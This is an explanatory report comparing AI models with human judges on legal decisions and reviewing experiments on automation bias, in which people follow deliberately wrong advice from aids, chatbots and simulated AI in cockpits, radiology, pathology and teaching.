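The best-known recent comparisons come from the University of Chicago. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Other researchers had already given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges. The experiment had a 2 × 2 design, with four versions of the case. Each version portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision was either consistent or inconsistent with precedent. The model received the facts, the legal arguments, the relevant law and summaries of earlier decisions, and had to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

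Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The professional judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like a human judge, with little success. They call it a "formalist" judge, meaning one who applies the legal rules and disregards everything else. The size of the sympathy effect is uncertain because there were only 31 judges, about eight for each of the experiment's four versions.

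In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a more routine question. They borrowed the design of Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), which asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann take to be the state where both parties live. If two Nebraskans collide in Kansas, a Wyoming court should apply Kansas law and a South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law. Klerman and Spamann created eight versions of the case by varying the court, swapping the accident state and the home state, and making either the plaintiff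 or the defendant more sympathetic.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study, also gives the other models' scores.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
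| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

With two possible answers, 52% is close to chance, but a consistent error could also produce that score. A judge who always applied the law of the accident's location would be right in all the Wyoming versions and wrong in all the South Dakota ones, scoring exactly 50%. Some judges may have done this. Klerman and Spamann note in their summary, which Lutzi (2023) published under the paper's title, that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to decide by the older rule of location. That pattern reflects a consistent mistake about doctrine, or perhaps a preference for the older doctrine, rather than random error.

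It cannot be the whole explanation, because the judges also erred under the Wyoming rule. The fullest account of the second study, the French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, reports that they followed the law somewhat more often in Wyoming, but not by a statistically significant margin. Every judge was right in two of the eight versions, both set in Wyoming, but each version had only seven or eight judges, so the result for any single version is weak evidence. Klerman and Spamann acknowledge that the design is also flawed because the rule and the standard differ in content as well as in form. A judge who simply thinks that the accident's location ought to matter will therefore look like a judge whom rules constrain better than standards.

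In the accident case, the sympathetic party did not do significantly better with either the judges or GPT-5, though the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs. The two studies therefore differ on the assumption that feelings sway human judges. In the war-crimes appeal, feelings about the defendant seem to have influenced the judges. In the accident case, the judges departed from the law about half the time, but sympathy does not explain why.

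### Whether a departure is an error

An extract in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the first result shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, which may be the same thing. Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom. They wrote in the first paper that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. The US bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) recounts that they took GPT-4o's resemblance to the students as a clue that it had judged less well than the professionals, since they reasoned that the model must be worse unless students judge better than professional judges.

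This argument assumes that the professionals' way of deciding is better, which is the point in dispute. The studies that Grove and colleagues pooled give some reason to doubt it, since experience did little to improve experts' performance relative to formulas. Unlike the judgements in those studies, however, a decision on an appeal can't be checked against an outcome. Posner and Saran accept in their introduction that whether the model judged better or worse may depend less on progress in AI than on questions of legal philosophy that scholars have disputed for centuries.

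In the second paper they count any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but warn that it may not be one. A standard such as South Dakota's deliberately gives the judge some discretion, and a judge who uses it to avoid an unjust result has done nothing wrong. This defence works less well for Wyoming, whose rule leaves almost no discretion. The judges in the accident case sometimes simply got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

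If judges depart from a rule to prevent injustice rather than by mistake, they should do so more in cases where the rule works badly, and different judges should tend to do so in the same cases. The departures in the accident case show little sign of this pattern. In the war-crimes appeal, they varied with how the papers portrayed the defendant. A defendant's character may be relevant to the length of a sentence, but it is hard to see why it should be relevant to whether the lower court applied the law correctly. Deciding by sympathy helps likeable defendants, but it also leaves unlikeable ones with convictions that the same judge might otherwise have reversed.

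Katz and Zamir provide better evidence that human flexibility has value. Their experiments used cases in which legal rules conflicted with justice in the particular case. People balanced the two, but models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. Because the models do not balance law and justice by themselves, whoever writes the instruction largely settles the conflict before the model sees a case.

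Posner attributes the models' formalism to their training on the "official story" of law. Judges write opinions as if the rules had dictated the result, even where other considerations moved them, and textbooks idealise the process further. A model trained on these texts learns how judges justify decisions, not how they reach them. The French article adds that the formalism may also come from developers training the models to respect the rule of law. Posner also objects that an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but if the official story is as misleading as Posner believes, the same is true of many judicial opinions.

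### Emotion as part of judgement

Treating AI as the objective guide and the human as the executor assumes that emotion corrupts judgement. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the 17th century that a good judge should set aside all fear, anger, hatred, love and compassion. In "The Persistent Cultural Script of Judicial Dispassion" (2011), the law professor Terry Maroney argues that this ideal rests on bad psychology. An emotion usually includes an assessment of a situation. A judge who feels angry during testimony has probably noticed something, perhaps that a witness is lying or that a lawyer is bullying someone. The anger directs the judge's attention to it and provides a motive to act. The anger may also be mistaken, so Maroney recommends that judges notice and examine their emotions rather than try to suppress them, which takes effort they need for the case.

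Francesco Contini, Alessandra Minissale and Stina Bergman Blix made the related argument in 2024 that feeling and reasoning are intertwined in how courts reach decisions. Doubt, for example, is partly a feeling, and it prompts a judge to go back to the file and check whether two statements are compatible. Someone who felt equally comfortable with every conclusion would have no reason to recheck any particular one. A program can run a consistency check without feeling anything, so this argument about human reasoning leaves open whether a machine could reach the same results by other means.

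Solove and Matsumi, two privacy-law scholars, cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions involve "an awareness of value or importance". This helps explain why arguments for formulas and arguments for emotion often address different questions. Meehl's successors studied predictions, such as who will succeed in a job. A warm feeling towards an applicant can be checked against how the applicant later performs, and experts' poor results with interview data suggest that such feelings are often a bad guide. Nussbaum and Maroney are mostly concerned with what matters and how much. A judge who pities a defendant for stealing food is recognising that hunger makes the theft less blameworthy. Because this is a judgement about blame rather than a prediction, no record of later offences could show it to be wrong.

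Solove and Matsumi use the term "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines would make better decisions because people are biased, slow and inconsistent. They accept that people have these flaws but deny that the conclusion follows. They argue that machines decide differently, so comparing the two is like comparing apples with oranges, "not rotten apples to fresh ones". Automated systems favour factors that someone has quantified. They can also draw attention away from questions they do not answer. A court that debates whether a tool predicts reoffending accurately may never discuss how much the risk of reoffending should count in a sentence, which, like the choice of target, is a value judgement.

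The reply correctly rejects a hasty inference, but it does not show that people decide better. Where everyone accepts the outcome as a measure of success, studies have found that formulas usually matched or outperformed people. Some of the essay's premises are also out of date. Solove and Matsumi wrote it for a symposium in November 2023 and mostly had scoring tools in mind, whereas language models can read a reference letter or a victim's statement without anyone first reducing it to numbers. The claim that machines cannot handle conflicting goals holds up better, given what Katz and Zamir found.

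Solove and Matsumi also defend human inconsistency, arguing that a bias does less harm when people apply it unevenly. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject half of all applicants with a foreign surname. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same applicant is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten buy the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 1 in 2. Inconsistency therefore helps people who can apply elsewhere, but not a defendant, who has only one judge.

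### Human-like biases in language models

Formulas are not affected by fatigue or attachment to a first idea, but language models learn from human writing and human ratings, so they may pick up human biases. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias when a rule conflicted with the best overall consequences. Omission bias, which is unrelated to the omission errors of automation bias, is the tendency to judge harmful inaction more leniently than equally harmful action.

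In a follow-up with 474 people, most of the models tended to answer "no" to a moral question however it was worded, a bias that people did not share. Such a model may say "no" to a user who asks whether to report a colleague and also to one who asks whether to keep quiet, which gives them opposite advice. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers then compared versions of a model with and without the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source. If so, some of the bias comes from developers' attempts to make the models helpful and careful.

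Studies of legal decisions found biases too. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, the models were more consistent than human jurors but showed similar biases, particularly against White defendants and in cases with several accusations. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on judicial fairness in *LLMs on Trial* and found widespread inconsistency and bias. The low variability that Katz and Zamir measured is not evidence against bias, because a model can apply a bias consistently.

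These results come from particular models, most of which are now old. In the accident case, the score for OpenAI's models rose from 50% with GPT-4.1 to 100% with GPT-5, so a weakness in reasoning may not last long. A bias that comes from chatbot training may not disappear in the same way, since a model can become very good at applying rules and still lean towards "no" when no rule applies. Finding out whether either problem remains requires testing the current model on the current task.

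### Questions without an agreed answer

Comparisons of accuracy depend on a standard that both sides accept. Klerman and Spamann could mark a decision wrong because the doctrine implied that one state's law applied. Solove and Matsumi argue that a prison sentence may have no correct length, because the right length depends on what punishment is for. Even a prediction of reoffending is hard to check, because the sentence affects whether the person reoffends.

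Researchers sometimes use expert preference in place of a right answer. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 US law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing which came from a machine. They preferred the language models' answers to their colleagues' 75.33% of the time. Because the judging was blind, this is good evidence that the models explain contract law well by professional standards, but it is weaker evidence that they would decide cases well. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, grants that AI can sound like a judge when presenting facts, summarising evidence and stating the law, but denies that it can effectively replace one. Posner also considers AI-written opinions hard to distinguish from human ones, though he wants a person to decide close cases.

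The experiments with judges also gave people and models the same written file. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out what a judge might learn by questioning a witness, or what a recruiter might learn by phoning a former employer. Such inquiries are how people discover "broken legs", the rare facts that should override a formula's prediction. A formula's win on a fixed file is therefore weak evidence about cases in which the person can find out more.

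Comparing the accuracy of a human and an AI also does not show how much either could add to the other. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 applicants and a recruiter on 80. If the recruiter is right only where the AI is also right, the recruiter cannot correct any of the AI's mistakes. But the recruiter could also reach 80 by being right on 72 of the 90 applicants the AI gets right and 8 of the 10 it gets wrong. At least one of them would then be right on 98 applicants. To get all 98 right, the recruiter would have to overrule the AI on those 8 applicants without overruling it on the 18 where only the AI is right.

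## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

Everyday records rarely show whether reviewers rely on an AI appropriately, because wrong recommendations may go unnoticed. Experimenters therefore choose cases whose right answers they know, plant errors in the AI's advice, and count how often people follow the wrong advice.

Some researchers compare people who see the wrong advice with people who don't, or compare each person's answers with and without it, to separate the advice's effect from errors people would have made anyway. Others compare answers given after wrong advice with answers given after correct advice, but that difference also includes any benefit from the correct advice.

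### Pilots and students in simulated flight

Aviation researchers ran the best-known early experiments. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared different kinds of checklist in a simulated engine emergency. According to the figures that later writers usually quote, 75% of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its wrong advice, compared with 25% of those with a paper one. Because some pilots went wrong even without automation, the automated checklist can account for only about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

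Mosier, Skitka and Heers later had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to falsely remember seeing cues they had expected. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. It may be that careful pilots are more inclined to feel accountable.

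In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes a simpler experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

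Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it on an average of 3.92 of the six occasions, and only one student never did. On average, students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

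Skitka's totals make it possible to work out where each group gained and lost.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events the aid announced wrongly | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided students did worse overall, even though they seem to have received full marks on the six wrongly announced events because they had no aid to mislead them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick nevertheless report in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the events that the aid missed but not of the total score. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said that the disparity should cause alarm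 about cockpit design.

Whether an aid does more good than harm depends on how often it is wrong. Let r be people's accuracy with right advice, w their accuracy with wrong advice, a their accuracy alone, and e the share of advice that is wrong. With the aid, their average accuracy is (1 − e) × r + e × w, which equals r − e × (r − w). This is higher than a as long as

e < (r − a) ÷ (r − w)

In Skitka's experiment, r was 94.4%, w was 47.0% and a was 83.7%, so the limit is 10.7 ÷ 47.4, or about 23%. The aid failed on 12% of events, well below the limit. People might treat an aid with a different error rate differently, which could change the limit.

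### Doctors reading images

In the best-known medical experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists in 2023 to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers simulated the AI and made 12 of its 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When they were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

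Experience helped, although even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how these radiologists would have rated the images alone. If the inexperienced group would have got 60% right alone, for example, then wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right advice raised it by about 20. The fall from about 80% to 19.8% is the sum of the two effects, so we can't calculate the limit on e without a figure for a.

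*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without an AI's markings. Some of the markings pointed to harmless features of the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these wrongly flagged scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. These changes may overstate the number of serious errors, because a reader could move one grade up the scale from "unremarkable" without diagnosing an aneurysm. Each group also had too few readers to support general conclusions about experience.

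Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells with help from a working AI, whose errors were its own rather than planted. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, mainly because the images came from several collections and it had trained on only one. The 28 experts made 560 estimates with its help. In 67 of them, the expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. These switches corrected 29 wrong estimates and made 38 right ones wrong, which is where the 7% given earlier comes from.

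By that count, siding with the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet when the experts had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points with the AI's help. Both results can hold because a small change from 24% to 26% crosses the 25% threshold, while a large correction from 80% to 60% does not. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells to work reliably, so a laboratory that uses the estimates to decide whether to run that test should care more about the 38 spoiled estimates than about the average.

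Rosbach and colleagues also measured how much each estimate contributed to the final one. A ten-point rise in the AI's estimate was associated with a rise of 4.4 points in the expert's final estimate, compared with 5.5 points for a ten-point rise in the expert's own first estimate. The AI's estimate influenced experts even when it was worse than their own, though less than when it was better. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which protects them from bad advice but may also lead them to make too little use of good advice.

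For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 spoiled estimates out of 280 both with and without the countdown, but they were further from the truth with it, by an average of 27.79 points compared with 19.42 without it. This difference is weak evidence because there were only 19 cases on each side and they varied widely. It is consistent with a firmer result from all the estimates, that experts moved further towards the AI under time pressure.

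### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven reasoning puzzles each. Every puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

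In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People were free to ignore it, and they opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Those working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

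In the paper's first experiment, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer on 79.8% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong and they had opened the chat. Across all the experiments, they gave the wrong answer from the chatbot on 73.2% of these puzzles, rejected it and found the right answer on 19.7%, and rejected it but were still wrong on 7.1%. Reports of how often people accepted the wrong answers therefore give both 80% and 73%.

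These percentages cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was set up to give wrong answers, people opened the chat on 52.8% of puzzles and followed its answer on 79.8% of those, or about 42% of all such puzzles. Even the 42% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, probably often with the same tempting answer. The wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, so it added only about 14 errors per 100 puzzles, though people followed it on about 42.

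Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They recorded people's answers but not how much thought went into them, so someone who worked through a puzzle, fell for the tempting answer and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered. The results for confidence are better evidence of a lack of scrutiny. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for people working alone, and those who faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

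The chatbot did more good than harm, even though it was wrong about half of the time. It raised accuracy by 25.2 points when right and lowered it by 14.3 when wrong. By the same formula as before, people would have done better alone only if it had been wrong on more than about 64% of puzzles. This limit was much lower for Skitka's aid because her students did well without help, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy more.

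In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Every participant also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and the time limit reduced accuracy on it from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not obviously make people more dependent on the chatbot. They opened the chat about as often as people without a limit and, once they had, followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% of the time, against 74.6%). But they were less able to do better than the chatbot. Across the experiments, when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one on only 6.2% of puzzles, about 12 percentage points less than without time pressure. More of their rejections ended in a different wrong answer.

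Correct advice from the chatbot more than made up for the lost time. Among people who consulted it at least twice, those with 30 seconds per puzzle solved 71.3% of the puzzles when its advice was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. These people chose to use the chatbot, so they may differ in other ways from those who did not.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a possible remedy. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so the improvement did not come simply from distrusting the chatbot. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the effects of the two can't be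 separated.

| Accuracy in the third experiment | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The bonus and feedback improved every figure, but they improved unaided accuracy most. Wrong chatbot advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with working alone for people who received the bonus and feedback, and by about 12 points for the others. People with the bonus and feedback would do better alone once about 47% of the advice was wrong, compared with about 69% for the others. Their average accuracy with the chatbot, 63.3%, was no better than their 64.2% without it. The unaided figures are less certain than the rest because they come from a single puzzle per person, but they suggest that people can double their rate of catching errors and still lose as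 much accuracy to wrong advice as before.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues reached a contrary conclusion. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving a recommendation. In the easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation against a guide.

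In these easier rounds, the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct recommendations far more often, the public 45.1% of the time and the cadets 44.4%. If this is correct, under-reliance was the more common failure, and the cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice but about as likely to reject correct advice.

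However, the rejection figures are probably too high. They are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The public had 1,592 of these rounds, and the AI was right in about half, or roughly 796. The 718 recorded rejections would then be about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count a failure to switch as a rejection, so the total almost certainly includes people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right.

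A rough correction can use the practice rounds, in which the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly. If they did equally well later, right advice contradicted their first answer about 380 times, and they switched about 80 times, rejecting the advice in nearly 80% of disagreements. Wrong advice contradicted them about 410 times, and they switched 143 times, or about 35%. People still rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, so the main finding seems to hold for the public. The same calculation for the cadets also supports the finding, but it depends on only a few dozen switches.

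Members of the public lost little by ignoring the AI, since it was wrong as often as it was right, but they didn't know that. Their own accuracy of 52% on a question with two possible answers was hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to consider a second opinion. They usually stuck to their first answers, which is evidence of under-reliance, or perhaps of people clicking through an online survey without much thought.

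Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the cadets' lower rate of commission errors to military education and experience with AI. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice, and they took the survey in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background, the public still switched to wrong advice 18.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the cadets. AI background did not predict who made these errors, which weakens the case that learning about AI protected the cadets. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way, which is a better sign that their trust was well calibrated.

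### Why the results range from 4% to 80%

The headline figures from these experiments seem to describe very different people.

| Experiment | Reported rate | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 65% followed | Events with a wrong instruction |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 54.5% to 80.2% rated wrongly | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion |
| Shaw and Nave, all experiments | 73.2% followed | Puzzles with a wrong chatbot that people consulted |
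| Kahn and colleagues, public | 9.0% switched | All easier rounds with AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 3.9% switched | All easier rounds with AI advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% switched | All estimates with AI advice |

Much of the range in these rates comes from their different denominators. Skitka's students followed an average of 3.92 wrong instructions in 100 events, so their rate across all events is 3.9%, the same as the cadets'. The high figures also include people who would have been wrong without the advice, while the low ones count only people who changed their answer.

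The results still differ when we count only cases with wrong advice. The cadets switched in about 8% of those cases, while Skitka's students followed the aid in 65%. One likely reason is that Kahn and colleagues asked participants for an answer before showing the advice and then reminded them of that answer, while Skitka's students had no answer of their own to defend.

When a case is hard, people have less reason to trust their own answer and may defer to the AI more readily, but they also have less accuracy to lose. Shaw and Nave chose puzzles that most people get wrong and had the chatbot give the mistaken answer that people tend to reach. This makes following the chatbot very common but limits how many extra errors it causes. Skitka's events were easy to notice, so nearly every one that the aided students missed was an error they would not have made alone.

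Some kinds of advice were much easier to check than others. Adding up the prices of the bat and ball takes a few seconds, while checking an estimate of tumour cells requires a pathologist to count them, which takes too long for routine work. Skitka's students only needed to look at a gauge, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. Unlike the cadets, who only had to look at the aircraft, the students were also busy with the joystick, and even a quick check can be easy to skip when something else demands attention.

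Stakes probably matter too, since people improved so much when Shaw and Nave offered 20 cents and immediate feedback. But no participant in these experiments could harm a patient or lose an aircraft. People might check more carefully when lives are at risk, or they might defer more because they fear blame for overruling the machine. No experiment here varied all of these conditions together, so it is impossible to say how much of the range of results each one explains.

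### Laboratory tasks and ordinary work

Researchers need the AI to make many errors to get useful data from a short session. The simulated AI was wrong on 30% of Dratsch's mammograms, and the advice from Shaw and Nave's chatbot and in the aircraft task was wrong about half of the time. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong this often. The mix of cases can also be unrealistic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how radiologists respond to AI and to a high rate of cancer, using a set of mammograms in which half of the women had the disease. In a large Swedish trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, screening found between 5 and 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The cancer rate in the test set was therefore about 80 to 100 times the rate found in that trial.

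It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. People who see an AI fail repeatedly may become more careful than they would be at work, so experiments could understate how often people follow a rare error. But rare errors also do less total damage. If an AI is wrong in 6 of every 100 cases and people follow 65% of its errors, they make about 39 mistakes per 1,000 cases. If it is wrong in 1 case per 1,000, they make at most one, even if they follow every error. To estimate how many mistakes to expect, an employer therefore needs the AI's error rate on its own cases as well as an experimental estimate of how often people follow errors.

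Participants also had less information than they would at work. Rosbach and colleagues showed pathologists small areas of tissue without the patient's history or other views of the slide, and acknowledge that this may have made the pathologists less diligent. They add that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a ten-second countdown. A radiologist in a hospital can look at earlier scans, ask a colleague or order another test, which could help catch errors if something first makes the radiologist doubt the AI.

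Wharton Executive Education (2026) says Shaw and Nave's findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people. Shaw and Nave are more careful, noting that they used one kind of reasoning task in a single session, and that people who use an AI for months might learn to spot its errors or might come to trust it more. Few management decisions resemble the study's puzzles, which have one right answer and a built-in trap.

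A more basic objection is that following a usually reliable aid without checking may be sensible. Checking is worthwhile when

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose that an error takes 100 minutes to fix and that a check always finds it. If the advice is wrong 6% of the time, checking saves an average of 6 minutes. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, checking saves an average of only 6 seconds. Someone who skips a one-minute check of the more reliable system is making a reasonable choice, but in an experiment that person would follow every planted error and appear badly biased. When an error could kill a patient, even long checks are worthwhile.

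Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy, and their data provide an example. Nobody told the participants that the chatbot had instructions to mislead them, so they could reasonably expect it to be fairly reliable. Copying all its answers would have given them a score of about 50%, slightly more than the 45.8% that people achieved alone. But copying would have lowered the average score of people with bonuses and feedback, who got 64.2% right alone.

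The same defence is weaker for Skitka's students. They had gauges and a map on the same screen as the aid, and they knew these were always right. Students with the aid kept the target centred no better than students without it and found the session just as difficult, so ignoring the gauges and map does not seem to have saved attention for the joystick.

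## Experiments on the AI label and on bias passed to people

Skitka's students may have followed wrong instructions because they trusted the aid too much, or because they did not look at the gauges. The difference matters for the assumption that AI is the objective guide and the human the executor, because someone who never looks may have no opinion about whether machines are objective.

### Saving effort and trusting too much

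Jovchevski and colleagues find both explanations in the research. In the one they call the cognitive-heuristic account, people save mental effort by using a recommendation instead of searching for information themselves. Skitka and colleagues favoured this account in 2000, after finding that commission errors were only weakly related to the belief that computers decide better than people. In their earlier work, the same belief had strongly predicted compliance, but the contradicting information was easy to see. They concluded that attention and effort matter more when the information is harder to get.

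In the overtrust account, people trust a system more than its performance warrants. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

Jovchevski and colleagues use the two accounts to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system's recommendation, or its lack of one, without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. For example, a recruiter invites a highly ranked applicant without opening the CV and so misses the lack of a licence. In strong automation bias, the person has taken in that evidence and follows the system anyway, as when the recruiter notices that the licence is missing but invites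 the applicant because of the high score. The employer's records would look the same in both cases.

Among real experiments, they cite Rosbach's, in which pathologists gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 38 estimates. They count these as strong automation bias. A reviewer of their paper objected that switching may have been rational for pathologists who were unsure of their estimates and had seen the AI do well.

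Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's real performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They judge this by whether the resulting decisions were right, which is a doubtful test of a single case. If an AI is right in 6 of every 10 disagreements, always deferring to it is better than never deferring, yet 4 of the 10 decisions will look biased afterwards. Their example is more convincing: a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy and knows that the AI's training data contained too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's. If the officer still accepts the AI's high-risk label because the system is usually accurate, low confidence does not justify the decision, since the officer had a specific reason to doubt the AI here.

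### Identical advice under different labels

Experiments that label advice as coming from an AI or from a person can test whether trust in the machine matters. If people accepted advice only to save effort, they would accept it equally often under either label. A difference between the labels means that beliefs about the source play some part, though it does not show whether people looked at the contrary evidence.

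In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. Their paper made "algorithm aversion" a common term. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and called this "algorithm appreciation". These two findings, the best known in this area, are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. People also tend to accept algorithms less readily for moral or emotional questions than for measurable ones.

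Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 label experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Some then received advice to cooperate, supposedly from an AI or a human expert. Among players who had thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so on the AI's advice. The expert's advice had no significant effect. These players had already considered the evidence and had to act against their own judgement to follow the advice, so this is better evidence of strong automation bias than the pathologists' estimates.

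### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest recent label experiment on professionals, with 1,339 working teachers in Greece.

1. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a list stating which of its five answers were correct.
2. The exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.
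3. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was three points too harsh. For the others, one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was three points too lenient.
4. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system.
5. The teacher entered a mark, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair mark in either direction.

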